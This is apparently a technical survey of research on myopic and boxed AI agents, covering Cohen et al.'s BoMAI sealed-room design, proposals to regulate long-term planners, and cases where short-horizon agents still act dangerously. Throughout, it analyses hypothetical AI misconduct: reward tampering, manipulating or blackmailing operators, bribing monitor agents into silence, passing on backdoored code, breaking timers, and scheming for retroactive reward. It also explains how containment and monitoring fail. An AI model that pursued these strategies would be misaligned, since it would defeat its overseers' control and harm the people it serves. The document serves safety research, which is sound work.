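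### Should the law restrict long-term planning?

The argument has led to a proposal for regulation. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that "long-term planning agents", which include but aren't limited to reinforcement learning agents, have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable ones, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

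The case for a ban, rather than required safety tests, is that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, likewise stresses systems that nobody can test safely. The calculation above gives one reason to take this seriously. An inspector who looks for open tampering will catch the agent with a time-scale of 5 steps but pass the one with a time-scale of 1,000 steps, because until it takes control it earns 98% of what an honest agent would.

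But a regulator couldn't tell from the discount factor alone whether an agent plans far enough ahead to be dangerous, because a shorter horizon is enough if the agent can take control sooner or give up less reward to do so. A trained system might also have no explicit discount factor to inspect.

*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than an agent's horizon, but they don't measure it. An agent that maximizes only its next reward could run for years without supervision, and a very patient agent could need human approval for each step.

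Bengio and colleagues mention short planning horizons as one of several ways to reduce the danger from agents, alongside narrow knowledge and a limited range of actions. They mean a limit on how far ahead the system can plan. An agent with such a limit might still value distant rewards, and could act on that preference if it found a way to plan further ahead.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

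Some researchers object that training with reward needn't produce a system that wants reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power theorems discussed earlier, argues this in his post "Reward is not the optimization target". One of Cohen's interviewers gives the example of a breeder who never uses treats, but breeds from the dog in each litter that does a trick best. After many generations the dogs do the trick very well, but none has ever had a treat or has any reason to raid the cupboard for one.

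Cohen has two main replies. First, an agent that faces new tasks after training needs some observation that indicates what to do, such as the score in an unfamiliar video game. Whether or not anyone calls this observation reward, it reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent may be able to interfere with. Second, he finds it hard to believe that a system could become much better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to maximize it. He accepts that narrow training can produce an agent that "just wants to win at chess". In his terms, this agent has an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis, so his third assumption fails.

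The interviewer then brings up evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, although few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to change human motives. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could try out a policy in imagined situations, including ones as new as sperm banks were, and correct the policy before those situations arose.

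The first reply is persuasive for agents that have to learn new goals as they go, but less so for systems that receive no reward or score after training. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use for some tasks. The second reply relies on a prediction about how good training methods will become. Neither reply shows how far ahead a trained agent would look. An agent that needs the score to get through 50 rounds of a game has a use for it during those rounds, but that doesn't mean it would give up anything for a score it might receive a year later.

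The objection hardly applies to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition. Everitt and colleagues count any agent that optimizes a reward signal as a reinforcement learning agent, so their analysis also starts from such agents. AIXI satisfies Cohen's second assumption by design and considers both distal and proximal hypotheses. Whether it tampers then depends on how much longer the proximal programs are than the distal ones, how much reward it would lose by testing them, how quickly it could stop people from interfering with its reward, and how many of the steps after that it counts.

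## Can ending the episode remove the incentive to gain power?

A designer who relies on a short horizon has to guess how quickly the agent could take control. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design meant to avoid this guess. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a variant of AIXI that maximizes only the current episode's reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the door opens. However fast the agent could act in the outside world, anything it gained there would come too late to increase that reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a revised and fuller account.

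### The room and the door

BoMAI's actions are pieces of text on a screen. A human operator sits in the room with the computer, reads them, and types back some text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time. If any steps of the episode remain, the computer fills them in with rewards of 0 and empty observations before the door opens. When an operator starts the next episode, the door locks again. A time limit stops any episode from lasting forever.

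The operator is there to evaluate the agent's work, not to act as a safeguard. A program could assign rewards for simple tasks, but judging whether an argument is good or a research proposal is promising requires a person.

The room has to block every signal while the door is closed. In the design sketched by Cohen and colleagues, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around them to stop radio waves. He types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They consider this risk to the operator smaller than the occupational risk of coal mining. They also consider whether he could signal by moving around and blocking neutrinos, but a person stops only about one neutrino every few years. They think a large company could afford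 to build such a room.

Simplified, the causal diagram looks like this:

```
Episode i          actions  →  room  →  rewards of episode i
                                ↓   (the door opens)
Between episodes          outside world
                                ↓   (an operator comes back in)
Episode i+1        actions  →  room  →  rewards of episode i+1
```

Every path of arrows from the actions of episode i through the outside world ends at the rewards of a later episode, so by the test of Everitt and colleagues BoMAI has no incentive to influence anything out there. The argument that outside power is useless to BoMAI has four steps:

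1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward of the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and that ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all the rewards of that episode.
4. So no change to the outside world helps it get the reward it is maximizing.

The argument needs both the room and the short horizon, as one can see by removing either:

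| | Counts only the current episode | Counts later episodes too |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | outside gains come too late to count | can talk the operator into doing something outside that raises later rewards |
| Computer on a network | can act outside and profit before the episode ends | can do both |

Inside the room, BoMAI still has instrumental incentives, including one to keep the door shut. If it expects a reward of 0.5 per step and the operator leaves with 90 steps to go, it loses 45 units of reward. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which presented an early version of the design, imagined an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. BoMAI would do best to answer no even if the truth were yes, because a yes would make him leave. Cohen accepted that the design works only for tasks that the operator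 can reward without leaving. He also agreed that the operator could give a single reward that ends the episode, which would remove the incentive to keep him there.

### How BoMAI learns and plans

AIXI averages over all its world-models when it plans. BoMAI picks the most probable one at the start of each episode and plans as if it were true. It runs through the following procedure:

```
1. Using the full record of all past episodes, find the most probable
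   world-model ν̂.
2. Calculate IG, the information BoMAI expects to gain if a human mentor
   chooses the actions in this episode.
3. With probability min(1, η · IG), hand the whole episode to the mentor.
4. Otherwise, choose the actions that maximize the expected value,
   according to ν̂, of r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m, the rewards of this episode.
```

The mentor is a different person from the operator. BoMAI also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. The constant η sets how readily BoMAI defers to the mentor.

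IG measures how far the mentor's episode would shift BoMAI's beliefs on average, both about the world and about the mentor. Formally, it is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between BoMAI's beliefs after the episode and before. Suppose only two world-models are left, and BoMAI already knows the mentor's policy and would learn from the episode which model is right. If the models are equally probable, IG is 1 bit, and with η = 1 the mentor is certain to take over. At odds of 99 to 1, IG is 0.08 bits and the mentor takes over with probability 8%, which falls to about 1% at 999 to 1.

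Cohen explained in the forum discussion why the agent doesn't explore on its own. The more sophisticated exploration rules he had looked at make an agent insatiably curious, so it would have to try killing everyone to check whether that led to reward. A human mentor controls the exploratory episodes instead, so they contain only actions a person chose.

Step 1 uses everything that has happened since the first episode, but step 4 adds up the rewards of only one episode. BoMAI can therefore get better at a task over thousands of episodes without ever giving up reward in one to gain more in another. Cohen gives an example in which the operator is a cancer researcher who asks for a research proposal, leaves to test it, and returns to report that it failed. BoMAI uses her report to choose its next proposal. It may have predicted that she would return with useful data, but that prediction gave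 it no reason to propose an informative experiment, since the data would help only in a later episode.

An agent that cares about only one episode has no reason to spend that episode learning for the next. BoMAI avoids this problem because a fixed rule, rather than the agent's interest in reward, decides when the mentor takes over.

### What the theorems guarantee about performance

The performance results assume that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption Prior Support. BoMAI's initial uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its priors, must also be finite. To satisfy Prior Support, BoMAI must consider an enormous number of hypotheses, including simulations of the entire world, so nobody could run it.

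The first theorem limits how often BoMAI needs the mentor. Let p_i be the probability that the mentor takes over episode i. Then:

```
E[ p_0² + p_1² + p_2² + … ]  ≤  η · Ent / (w_mentor · w_world)

Ent       = entropy of BoMAI's initial beliefs
w_mentor  = initial weight of the mentor's true policy
w_world   = initial weight of the true environment
```

The proof relies on BoMAI starting with finite uncertainty, which limits the total information it can gain. The expected gain from an episode is at least p_i times the gain expected from a mentor's episode. Since p_i is at most η times the gain from a mentor's episode, the expected gain from each episode is at least p_i²/η. The total gain is limited, so the sum of the squares can't exceed the bound.

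It follows that p_i goes to zero, but the mentor may never become entirely unnecessary. If p_i were 1/i from the first episode on, its squares would add up to about 1.6, yet the mentor would keep taking over occasional episodes forever. The bound can also be huge. It contains a factor of about 10^301 if the true environment and the mentor's policy together start with a weight of 2^(−1000). Cohen and colleagues suggest that one mentor could serve many copies of BoMAI, and that BoMAI's owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with its performance. They would then lose the guarantee of further improvement.

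Two more theorems show that, with probability 1, the most probable world-model becomes accurate about both the episodes that the mentor controls and those that BoMAI controls. The main performance result is that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. This follows because BoMAI's plan is always at least as good as the mentor's policy according to its world-model, and the model's predictions for both approach the truth. BoMAI can therefore fall short of the mentor by more than any given positive amount in only finitely many episodes.

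Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, because they doubt that anyone learns everything they could from what they see. They say that with enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject. They offer this as speculation, without proof.

The theorems don't promise accuracy about actions that neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever takes.

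### The memory-cell problem

Cohen and colleagues write that BoMAI's rewards for the episode are "set in stone" by the time the door opens. They immediately correct themselves, because the rewards are stored on a computer and someone can change them.

BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number that ends up in a certain memory cell, rather than the number that the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after he leaves, a process that eventually gets into the computer and sets the cell to the maximum.

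A shorter horizon wouldn't help. BoMAI would still maximize only the current episode's reward, but it would believe that this reward could change after the episode ended. Even an agent that counted a single reward would have a reason to alter the cell that held it. The causal diagram is correct, but an agent with different beliefs can still act contrary to it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a safe-looking diagram of an agent's situation doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

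As with Cohen's camera and magic box, the agent can't use experience to tell the two hypotheses apart either, because both predict the same rewards until someone tampers with the memory. If the memory-cell hypothesis starts out three times as probable as the other, it will still be three times as probable after a million ordinary episodes. Unlike the camera hypothesis, the memory-cell hypothesis also removes the cut-off at the end of the episode.

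BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, so it ignores the memory-cell hypothesis as long as some other model is more probable. If the memory-cell hypothesis becomes the most probable, BoMAI acts as though the hypothesis were certain. An agent that averaged over its models, as AIXI does, would always give the hypothesis some weight, and even a weight of one in a billion could decide between two plans that were otherwise equally good.

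Beliefs other than the one about the memory cell could also give BoMAI an incentive to influence events after an episode ends. A commenter on the forum asked whether BoMAI, after a bad start to episode 117, might get people to rerun that episode many times with better rewards, hoping to be one of the luckier copies. Cohen replied that in BoMAI's ordinary world-models episode 117 happens once. One could construct a model in which the reward belongs to a randomly chosen copy, but the operator would have to leave the room to make the copies, so a remedy for the memory cell has to cover this model too.

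### Making it expensive to model the outside world

The remedy is a prior that makes such hypotheses improbable. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Cohen and colleagues give every machine two work tapes, one with only ℓ cells and one that is endless. The endless tape is available only between episodes, when the machine can use it without limit but can't output any observations or rewards.

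A model in which the operator's typing is the reward fits this arrangement easily because, during the episode, it only has to track the room, which can be in a limited number of states. It can wait until the episode is over to work out what happened outside. In the memory-cell model, the reward depends on events outside the room. The model has to output that reward during the episode, so it must work out those events in advance on the short tape, which should take more cells.

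The prior then penalizes cells. The 2019 version multiplies a model's weight by a constant β, between 0 and 1, for each cell of the short tape. A machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling their number is as good as adding a cell, so the 2021 version charges for those as well:

```
space  =  ℓ + log2 S

weight of a model  ∝  β^space / (S² · N_S)

S    = number of internal states of the machine
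N_S  = number of different machines with S states
```

If the memory-cell model needs 20 more units of space than its rival, its relative weight falls by a factor of about a million at β = 0.5 and by a factor of 10^20 at β = 0.1. The penalty has to outweigh any other advantage the model has, which is why the safety theorem is about very small values of β.

A strong penalty can also slow learning, because it applies to useful detail too. As an invented example, suppose an accurate model of the operator needs 1,000 more units of space than a crude one, and ignore the other factors in the prior. BoMAI then needs 1,000 bits of evidence before it prefers the accurate model at β = 0.5, but almost 10,000 bits at β = 0.001. If each episode supplied one bit, BoMAI would take about 9,000 more episodes to reach the accurate model at the safer setting, β = 0.001.

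### The Space Requirements Assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if it meets two conditions. The rewards it predicts for an episode must match some feature of the real world, such as the number the operator types, under every possible sequence of actions. That feature must also not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode caused. The memory-cell model isn't benign, and neither is a model whose rewards match no recognizable feature of the real world.

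The Space Requirements Assumption is that any model which isn't benign, but still predicts what happens under BoMAI's policy accurately enough, uses more space than the true environment does. From it they derive the Eventual Benignity theorem:

```
As β → 0, the probability approaches 1 that after some episode i_0,
BoMAI's most probable world-model is always benign.
```

The proof first shows that, in the long run, the most probable model accurately predicts what happens under BoMAI's own policy. If β is small enough, this model very probably also uses no more space than the true environment from some point on. By the assumption, any accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than that, so the most probable model must eventually be benign and stay so. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in changing the outside world, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by "unambitious".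 They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, so the theorem is about whether BoMAI has an incentive to get its memory altered and doesn't cover what happens if someone alters it.

One check on whether the assumption is plausible used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a set of standard test environments for reinforcement learning. For each of ten environments, it compared the number of variables that describe the environment with the width of the largest layer in the smallest neural network whose agent scored above the median. Environments with more variables generally had wider networks. The widths were 8 to 24 for environments with two to four variables, 64 to 128 for those with six to eleven, and 400 and 1,600 for the two largest, which had 24 variables each.

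This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't settle the question. The environments differ in difficulty as well as size, as the two with 24 variables show. Several of the agents use methods such as deep Q-learning, whose networks estimate how good an action is without predicting what the environment will do next. Most importantly, the assumption is about how a model of the room compares with a model of the room plus part of the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say this comparison should be tested next, but they found no existing data on it.

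Even a good test of this kind would only support the intuition, because the assumption covers every accurate model that isn't benign. A single compact exception could break the theorem.

### What happens before the limit?

The theorem gives no way to calculate i_0, so nobody could tell whether BoMAI had reached it. Before i_0, the theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes, and one might be enough for a catastrophe.

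Cohen and colleagues answer this informally. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that it gets no more reward for an episode once someone opens the door, particularly if the mentor demonstrates this. They think BoMAI would take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it, because it never observes that world directly. By the time BoMAI knew enough to make a harmful plan, it would already know that the plan was useless. This argument is plausible for ordinary plans but less so for the memory cell, because repeatedly seeing the reward stop when the door opens doesn't count against that hypothesis.

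Another worry is that the most probable world-model might simulate agents that try to manipulate BoMAI. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, two of the prize-winning commenters, described a short program that simulates a universe in which intelligent aliens evolve. The aliens work out that someone is using their output as a prediction. They predict accurately until BoMAI relies on their predictions, and then give false ones that lead it to act in the aliens' interest. Their model would lose probability each time it was wrong, so the theorem would still hold, but people might not survive the false predictions. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such a model would at some point become the most probable, and accepted that this was far too high.

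That estimate applied to an earlier version of BoMAI, which penalized computing time instead of memory and included an antechamber that induced amnesia. Cohen and colleagues have since replaced both with the memory penalty. If the Space Requirements Assumption holds, this penalty also rules out the aliens' model in the long run, but the theorem still doesn't cover the early episodes.

One commenter doubted that the earlier construction achieved anything that trial and error wouldn't. If BoMAI acted on a false belief about its memory, the attempt would fail and the belief would lose probability, so this could happen only finitely often. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous attempts. In his argument, BoMAI rejects the idea of tampering without ever having tried it, which is a real advantage over learning from mistakes, provided that the prior leads BoMAI to reject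 it early enough.

The same discussion covered how much computation planning requires. BoMAI finds the best plan by evaluating every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. With only two possible actions per step, an episode of 100 steps has about 10^30 sequences. The commenter remarked that 10^30 people would probably find something cleverer to do than search through them all. Cohen answered that BoMAI isn't meant as a practical algorithm, and that a real system would replace the exhaustive search with a method that samples promising sequences. He added that someone would then have to check whether the approximation was still safe.

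### What the operator carries out of the room

The room keeps information in only while the door is closed. Once it opens, the operator leaves knowing everything BoMAI has told him, and BoMAI helps or harms the outside world only through him.

BoMAI has an incentive to manipulate the operator, and Cohen agreed in the forum discussion that it would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. But it has no incentive to influence what he does afterwards. Wei Dai still worried that BoMAI might win the operator over with a world view so persuasive that he spread it after he left, and that this world view could do lasting damage even though nobody had designed it to. Cohen thought this unlikely, arguing that extreme outcomes rarely happen unless something is optimizing for them. He compared it to the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which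 was reasonable to investigate but turned out to be unfounded.

Cohen also argued that people could correct the problem if it appeared. For example, they might partition the room and put a second person on the other side, whose only power was to end the episode if the operator seemed to be manipulated. Wei Dai objected that each round of corrections would give BoMAI another chance to hit on a catastrophic form of persuasion. They didn't resolve the disagreement, which depends on how likely a manipulated operator is to cause a disaster by accident. That probability can't be derived from theorems about BoMAI's incentives.

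Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail the more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by going home and doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that he would find the threat credible.

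Christiano pointed out that because BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, it produces answers that look good rather than answers that are good. Cohen suggests asking for a proposal in one episode and the best case against it in the next, so that the operators become better judges. Another variant puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question. In an ordinary debate, either agent could gain by taking control of the outside world and settling the argument by force. Inside the room, neither can gain this way, because both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

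This assumes that the room is sealed. One commenter argued that the design forces a choice between safety and usefulness. If the operator is easy to manipulate, BoMAI will manipulate him rather than do anything harder. If people make him difficult to manipulate, some unknown way of breaking out may become the easier route to reward. Cohen replied that BoMAI is safe because it has no use for the outside world, which is true if and only if the box is secure. He agreed that the commenter would be right if the box were not secure.

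Even if BoMAI's box leaked, the end of the episode might still offer some protection. As with any hard horizon, breaking out would increase BoMAI's reward only if the gain arrived before the episode ended, so its designers would still have to guess how fast it could act.

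## When do short-horizon agents still behave dangerously?

An agent's speed is only one of the things that can defeat a short horizon. The usual argument for short horizons is that gaining power takes time, so the extra reward arrives after the agent has stopped counting, and the agent has no reason to seek it. This relies on several assumptions:

- Nothing dangerous raises the agent's reward within its horizon.
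- The agent can't postpone the point at which it stops counting.
- An agent with no reason to cause harm won't cause it.
- No other agent does the long-term planning for it.
- Nobody can reward the agent later, in a way that it still counts, for what it does now.
- The agent really has the short horizon that its designers intended.

Any of them can fail while the rest hold.

### Harm within the horizon

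Reward tampering can raise an agent's reward at the very next step, so even a short-horizon agent can have a reason to do it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theory of reinforcement learning places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment. Under that assumption, the agent can raise its reward only by changing what the mechanism measures. The assumption is false if the reward is a number on a computer that the agent can reach, regardless of the agent's horizon.

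The people who give rewards are part of the environment too. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent that maximizes its overseer's immediate approval has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. One remedy is for the overseer to judge each action in a state of mind that the action hasn't influenced. But she has to learn about the action to judge it, and whatever she learns affects her. If the agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, for example, reading the propaganda may win her over, but she can't judge how the novel would affect its readers without reading it.

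A short horizon can make manipulation more attractive. In an example constructed for this report, honest answers earn an average of 0.7 per episode, and manipulation earns 0.9 unless the overseer notices it. This happens one time in ten, and the overseer then gives a reward of 0 and retires the agent for good. A myopic agent, which counts only the current episode, expects 0.81 from manipulation, so it manipulates. An agent that also counted later episodes, discounting each one by a further factor of γ, would stay honest at any γ above about 0.61, because the future reward lost through retirement would outweigh the gain from manipulation. To deter the myopic agent, the overseer has to make the reward for getting caught lower than −1.1 and give it before the episode ends.

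How much an agent can do within its horizon also depends on what counts as a step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present a method for training agents one step at a time, and give a turn of dialogue or a single web request as examples of natural steps. They advise making a step safely smaller than any act that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. This might still allow long steps for a weak agent, but they think the limit could be severe for a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know how small its steps would have to be.

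Episodes can also be longer than they look. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis of trained AI systems that might pursue reward or something close to it, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, even if they occur in different conversations. An AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to disempower humanity before then, but a takeover is much more plausible if the AI regards its whole deployment as one episode. Running many copies adds to the risk, since 10,000 copies that share one reward can do more work in an hour than a single copy does in a year.

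A short horizon does help overseers in one way, because quick tampering is easier to notice. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. But the AI may not believe the offer, and training it to pass the test may only teach it not to believe the next offer.

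### Moving the end of the horizon

In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses an agent that counts only one hour of reward. If a timer ends the hour, the agent can gain more reward by breaking the timer. Designers should therefore ask how long it would take to break the timer rather than to conquer the world.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per minute and must go 20 minutes without reward to stop the timer. Stopping it is worthwhile if this lengthens the hour by more than 20 minutes. If the attempt works only half the time, and failure loses only those 20 minutes, the extension must exceed 40 minutes. Once the timer has stopped, longer plans become worthwhile too. The earlier full-time plan, in which the agent stops work for 1,000 steps (here, minutes) and then doubles its reward, would be worthwhile if the hour were stretched to just over 2,000 minutes.

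The agent has this incentive because an event in the world ends its hour. AIXI with a hard horizon of H steps is different. Its formula adds up H rewards whatever happens outside, so it can't gain an extra one by breaking anything. (BoMAI would like to keep its door shut, but the sealed room limits what it can do with the extra time.)

But a fixed number of steps needn't take a fixed amount of time. Suppose AIXI counts only the next ten rewards, which normally arrive one second apart. If it can stall its input channel for a week between two of those rewards, a program it launched beforehand could use that week to secure the second one. A designer could prevent this by giving zero reward whenever an observation comes late, but the agent would then have a reason to tamper with the clock used to measure lateness.

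Farquhar and colleagues consider training an agent on a moving window, the rewards of the next M steps. They prefer this to discounting because it gives rewards beyond the window no direct weight, but those rewards can still influence the agent indirectly. With M = 10, the agent chooses its action at step 1 based on rewards up to step 11. The reward at step 11 depends partly on its action at step 10, which it chooses based on rewards up to step 20. They find the combined effect hard to predict, though probably more benign than ordinary long-term optimization.

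### Harm that the agent ignores

An agent that doesn't count the distant future has no reason to protect it. Suppose a myopic agent runs a factory, where skipping maintenance earns 1 extra unit of reward now but causes a breakdown that destroys 100 units later. If the agent has a hard horizon that ends before the breakdown, it skips maintenance every time. Over 1,000 separate episodes, it gains 1,000 units and destroys 100,000.

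A geometric discounter does the maintenance if 100γ^t is greater than 1, where t is the number of steps until the breakdown:

| Steps until the breakdown | Does the maintenance if γ exceeds | Time-scale (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 218 |

These thresholds assume that the breakdown lowers the agent's own reward. If other people bear the loss, a longer horizon doesn't help.

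The earlier button game from *Open Problems with Myopia* sets up the same choice, but there pressing is the desired behavior because it is a sign that the agent isn't deceptive. The same disposition that rules out long-term scheming also leads the agent to wreck the factory.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between removing a news recommender's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. A system with neither incentive may still change preferences as a side effect. Krueger et al. often prefer such a system, because one with a reason to preserve people's preferences might try to stop them from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

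Accidental harm will usually be less extreme than harm that an agent works towards, as Cohen argued about BoMAI's operator. The agent won't hide the damage or stop people from repairing it unless doing so also raises its immediate reward. But this helps little if the damage is irreversible. If people penalized the agent for later damage at the moment it acts, even a one-step agent would do the maintenance. But they would have to foresee the damage themselves, and the agent has no reason to tell them about it.

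### Help from agents with longer horizons

A short-horizon agent may take part in a long plan that someone else made. In Cohen's earlier example, guards accept an offer of maximal reward forever from a more advanced agent. That agent would create a helper to carry out the takeover, so the guards only have to let it happen. Cohen doesn't call this a coalition, because it involves no bargaining.

A short-sighted guard can be bribed with rewards that arrive within its horizon. Suppose the guard counts only the next five steps and receives a reward of 0.5 per step for reporting suspicious behaviour, for a total of 2.5. If a planner can raise that reward to 1 per step when the guard stays silent, silence yields 5 and the guard will prefer it. The planner can repeat this every five steps, so the guard can end up enabling a takeover without placing any value on the takeover itself.

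The planner must be able to deliver the reward, for instance by tampering with the guard's reward channel, and the guard must believe that it will. If the guard gets nothing when the planner doesn't deliver, it accepts only if it thinks the planner is more than 50% likely to keep its promise. If people had given the guard a reward of 0.9 per step for honest reports, that probability would have to exceed 90%. An upper limit on rewards therefore helps overseers who already reward their guards well, because the planner can't offer much more.

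Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that fitness-seeking AIs often need so little to be satisfied that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could easily win them over. For the same reason, developers can offer these AIs more than a rival does, if the developers know the rival exists.

Redwood Research expects an AI that seeks reward on its current episode to be a fairly honest monitor, even of a copy of itself. It gains nothing by protecting the copy, and hiding the copy's misbehaviour might lower its own reward. Such monitoring works less well once the copy's attacks are too subtle for people to recognize, since the monitor no longer expects a reward for reporting them. The copy might also persuade the monitor that it will reward silence after taking over. The copy would probably also have to get the attack past simpler monitors, which may be harder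 to persuade.

A myopic agent can behave dangerously even without an exchange of promises. Suppose a myopic programming agent is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, and a more capable AI offers it code that passes but contains a back door, which the capable AI will use next year. Searching for the back door would take time and bring no reward, so the programming agent submits the code as it is. It would also write and run a long-term planner if that brought the most reward, and its own horizon would not limit the horizon of the programs it launches.

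### Payment after the fact

If an agent's reward can arrive late, a distant party can influence the agent without giving it anything now. Redwood Research speculates that some AIs would expect future AIs to take over and retroactively reward them for having helped. These AIs would want reward for their present conduct but wouldn't mind waiting years for it. They might behave like schemers, meaning AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Redwood Research also speculates that outsiders might offer such incentives without infiltrating the AI developer.

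Whether a short horizon excludes such offers depends on what the horizon measures, which is easiest to see by comparing some ways of defining it:

| The agent counts reward | Can someone pay it years later? |
|---|---|
| until a fixed date | no |
| for its next H steps | yes, by pausing it and paying at the next step after it restarts |
| for the current episode, whenever the reward arrives | yes |
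| at all later steps, with geometric discounting | yes, at a reduced weight |

The second row holds because a pause takes up no steps, however long it lasts. Even an agent with a horizon of one step would count a reward that arrived after a 50-year pause.

Under geometric discounting, the number of steps matters instead. At γ = 0.99, a promise of 1 unit of reward per step forever, starting 1,000 steps from now, is worth about 0.004 units today. Such a distant promise could persuade the agent to do a small favour but not to make a large sacrifice, unless rewards have no upper limit.

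The party giving the reward also has to find out what the agent did, and different parties may want opposite things. An agent that considers a rebellious future AI and a grateful human government equally likely to reward it has no clear reason to help either, though it might still favour whichever would give the larger reward.

An agent whose horizon ends on a fixed date can still have instrumental incentives if it is unsure where it is in time. Redwood Research attributes one such case to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a myopic AI believes that a future AI has already taken over and is simulating it to reward those who help with a takeover. The reward would then arrive within the current episode.

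An original calculation shows that even a weak belief in the simulation can be enough. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for ordinary work and 0.49 if it secretly helps with a takeover, but would earn 1 for helping if it were in the simulation. The agent expects to earn more by helping if it gives the simulation a probability above about 2%. If AIXI were choosing between only these two hypotheses, it would help even if the simulation's program were up to five bits longer than the ordinary one.

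*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a similar case, in which pressing a button gives an agent 1 unit now but takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns more than a 10% probability to being past step 1,000 won't press it. The post suggests that planning with only the most probable world-model, as BoMAI does, might avoid such reasoning. One commenter objected that this fails if the agent thinks it is more likely than not to be in a simulation.

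The same post describes how an agent could act for the sake of later steps without any outside party. In the original button game, the agent may reason that its predecessor thinks the same way it does. If it refrains from pressing, its predecessor probably refrained too, which spares it the loss of 10. Refraining gives up 1, so it expects to be 9 better off. An agent with a different decision theory from AIXI's might reason this way, but AIXI wouldn't, because its formula treats the past as settled and doesn't use its present action as evidence about earlier ones.

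### Training can select for foresight

So far the agents have had their horizons by definition. A learning system, however, can come to behave as if it cared about later reward even if its designers set the discount factor to zero. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
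|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 0.5 more reward now and 1 less at the next step. A perfect planner would always defect at γ = 0 and cooperate at any γ above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues counted defection as passing the test, because cooperation would show that the learner was responding to rewards it was supposed to ignore.

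Krueger and colleagues' basic learner had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. A standard training algorithm adjusted this number using only the immediate reward, and the learner passed the test. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed the test. Failures were also more common with shorter intervals, which gave population-based training more chances to select among learners.

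There seem to be two causes. One is that an outer process that compares learners over several steps can favour those whose earlier cooperation improved their later rewards. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect with an outer process that maximized the total reward of each interval. This process produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

The other cause is a correlation between successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the last step, so it tends to be in the better situation and receive more reward. Population-based training therefore copies it even when the interval is a single step. A similar correlation caused errors in Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, even without a population. The agent mostly received 0 during periods of cooperation and −0.5 during periods of defection, which made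 cooperation look at least as good as defection. In three of five runs at γ = 0, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most cases, but it still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step.

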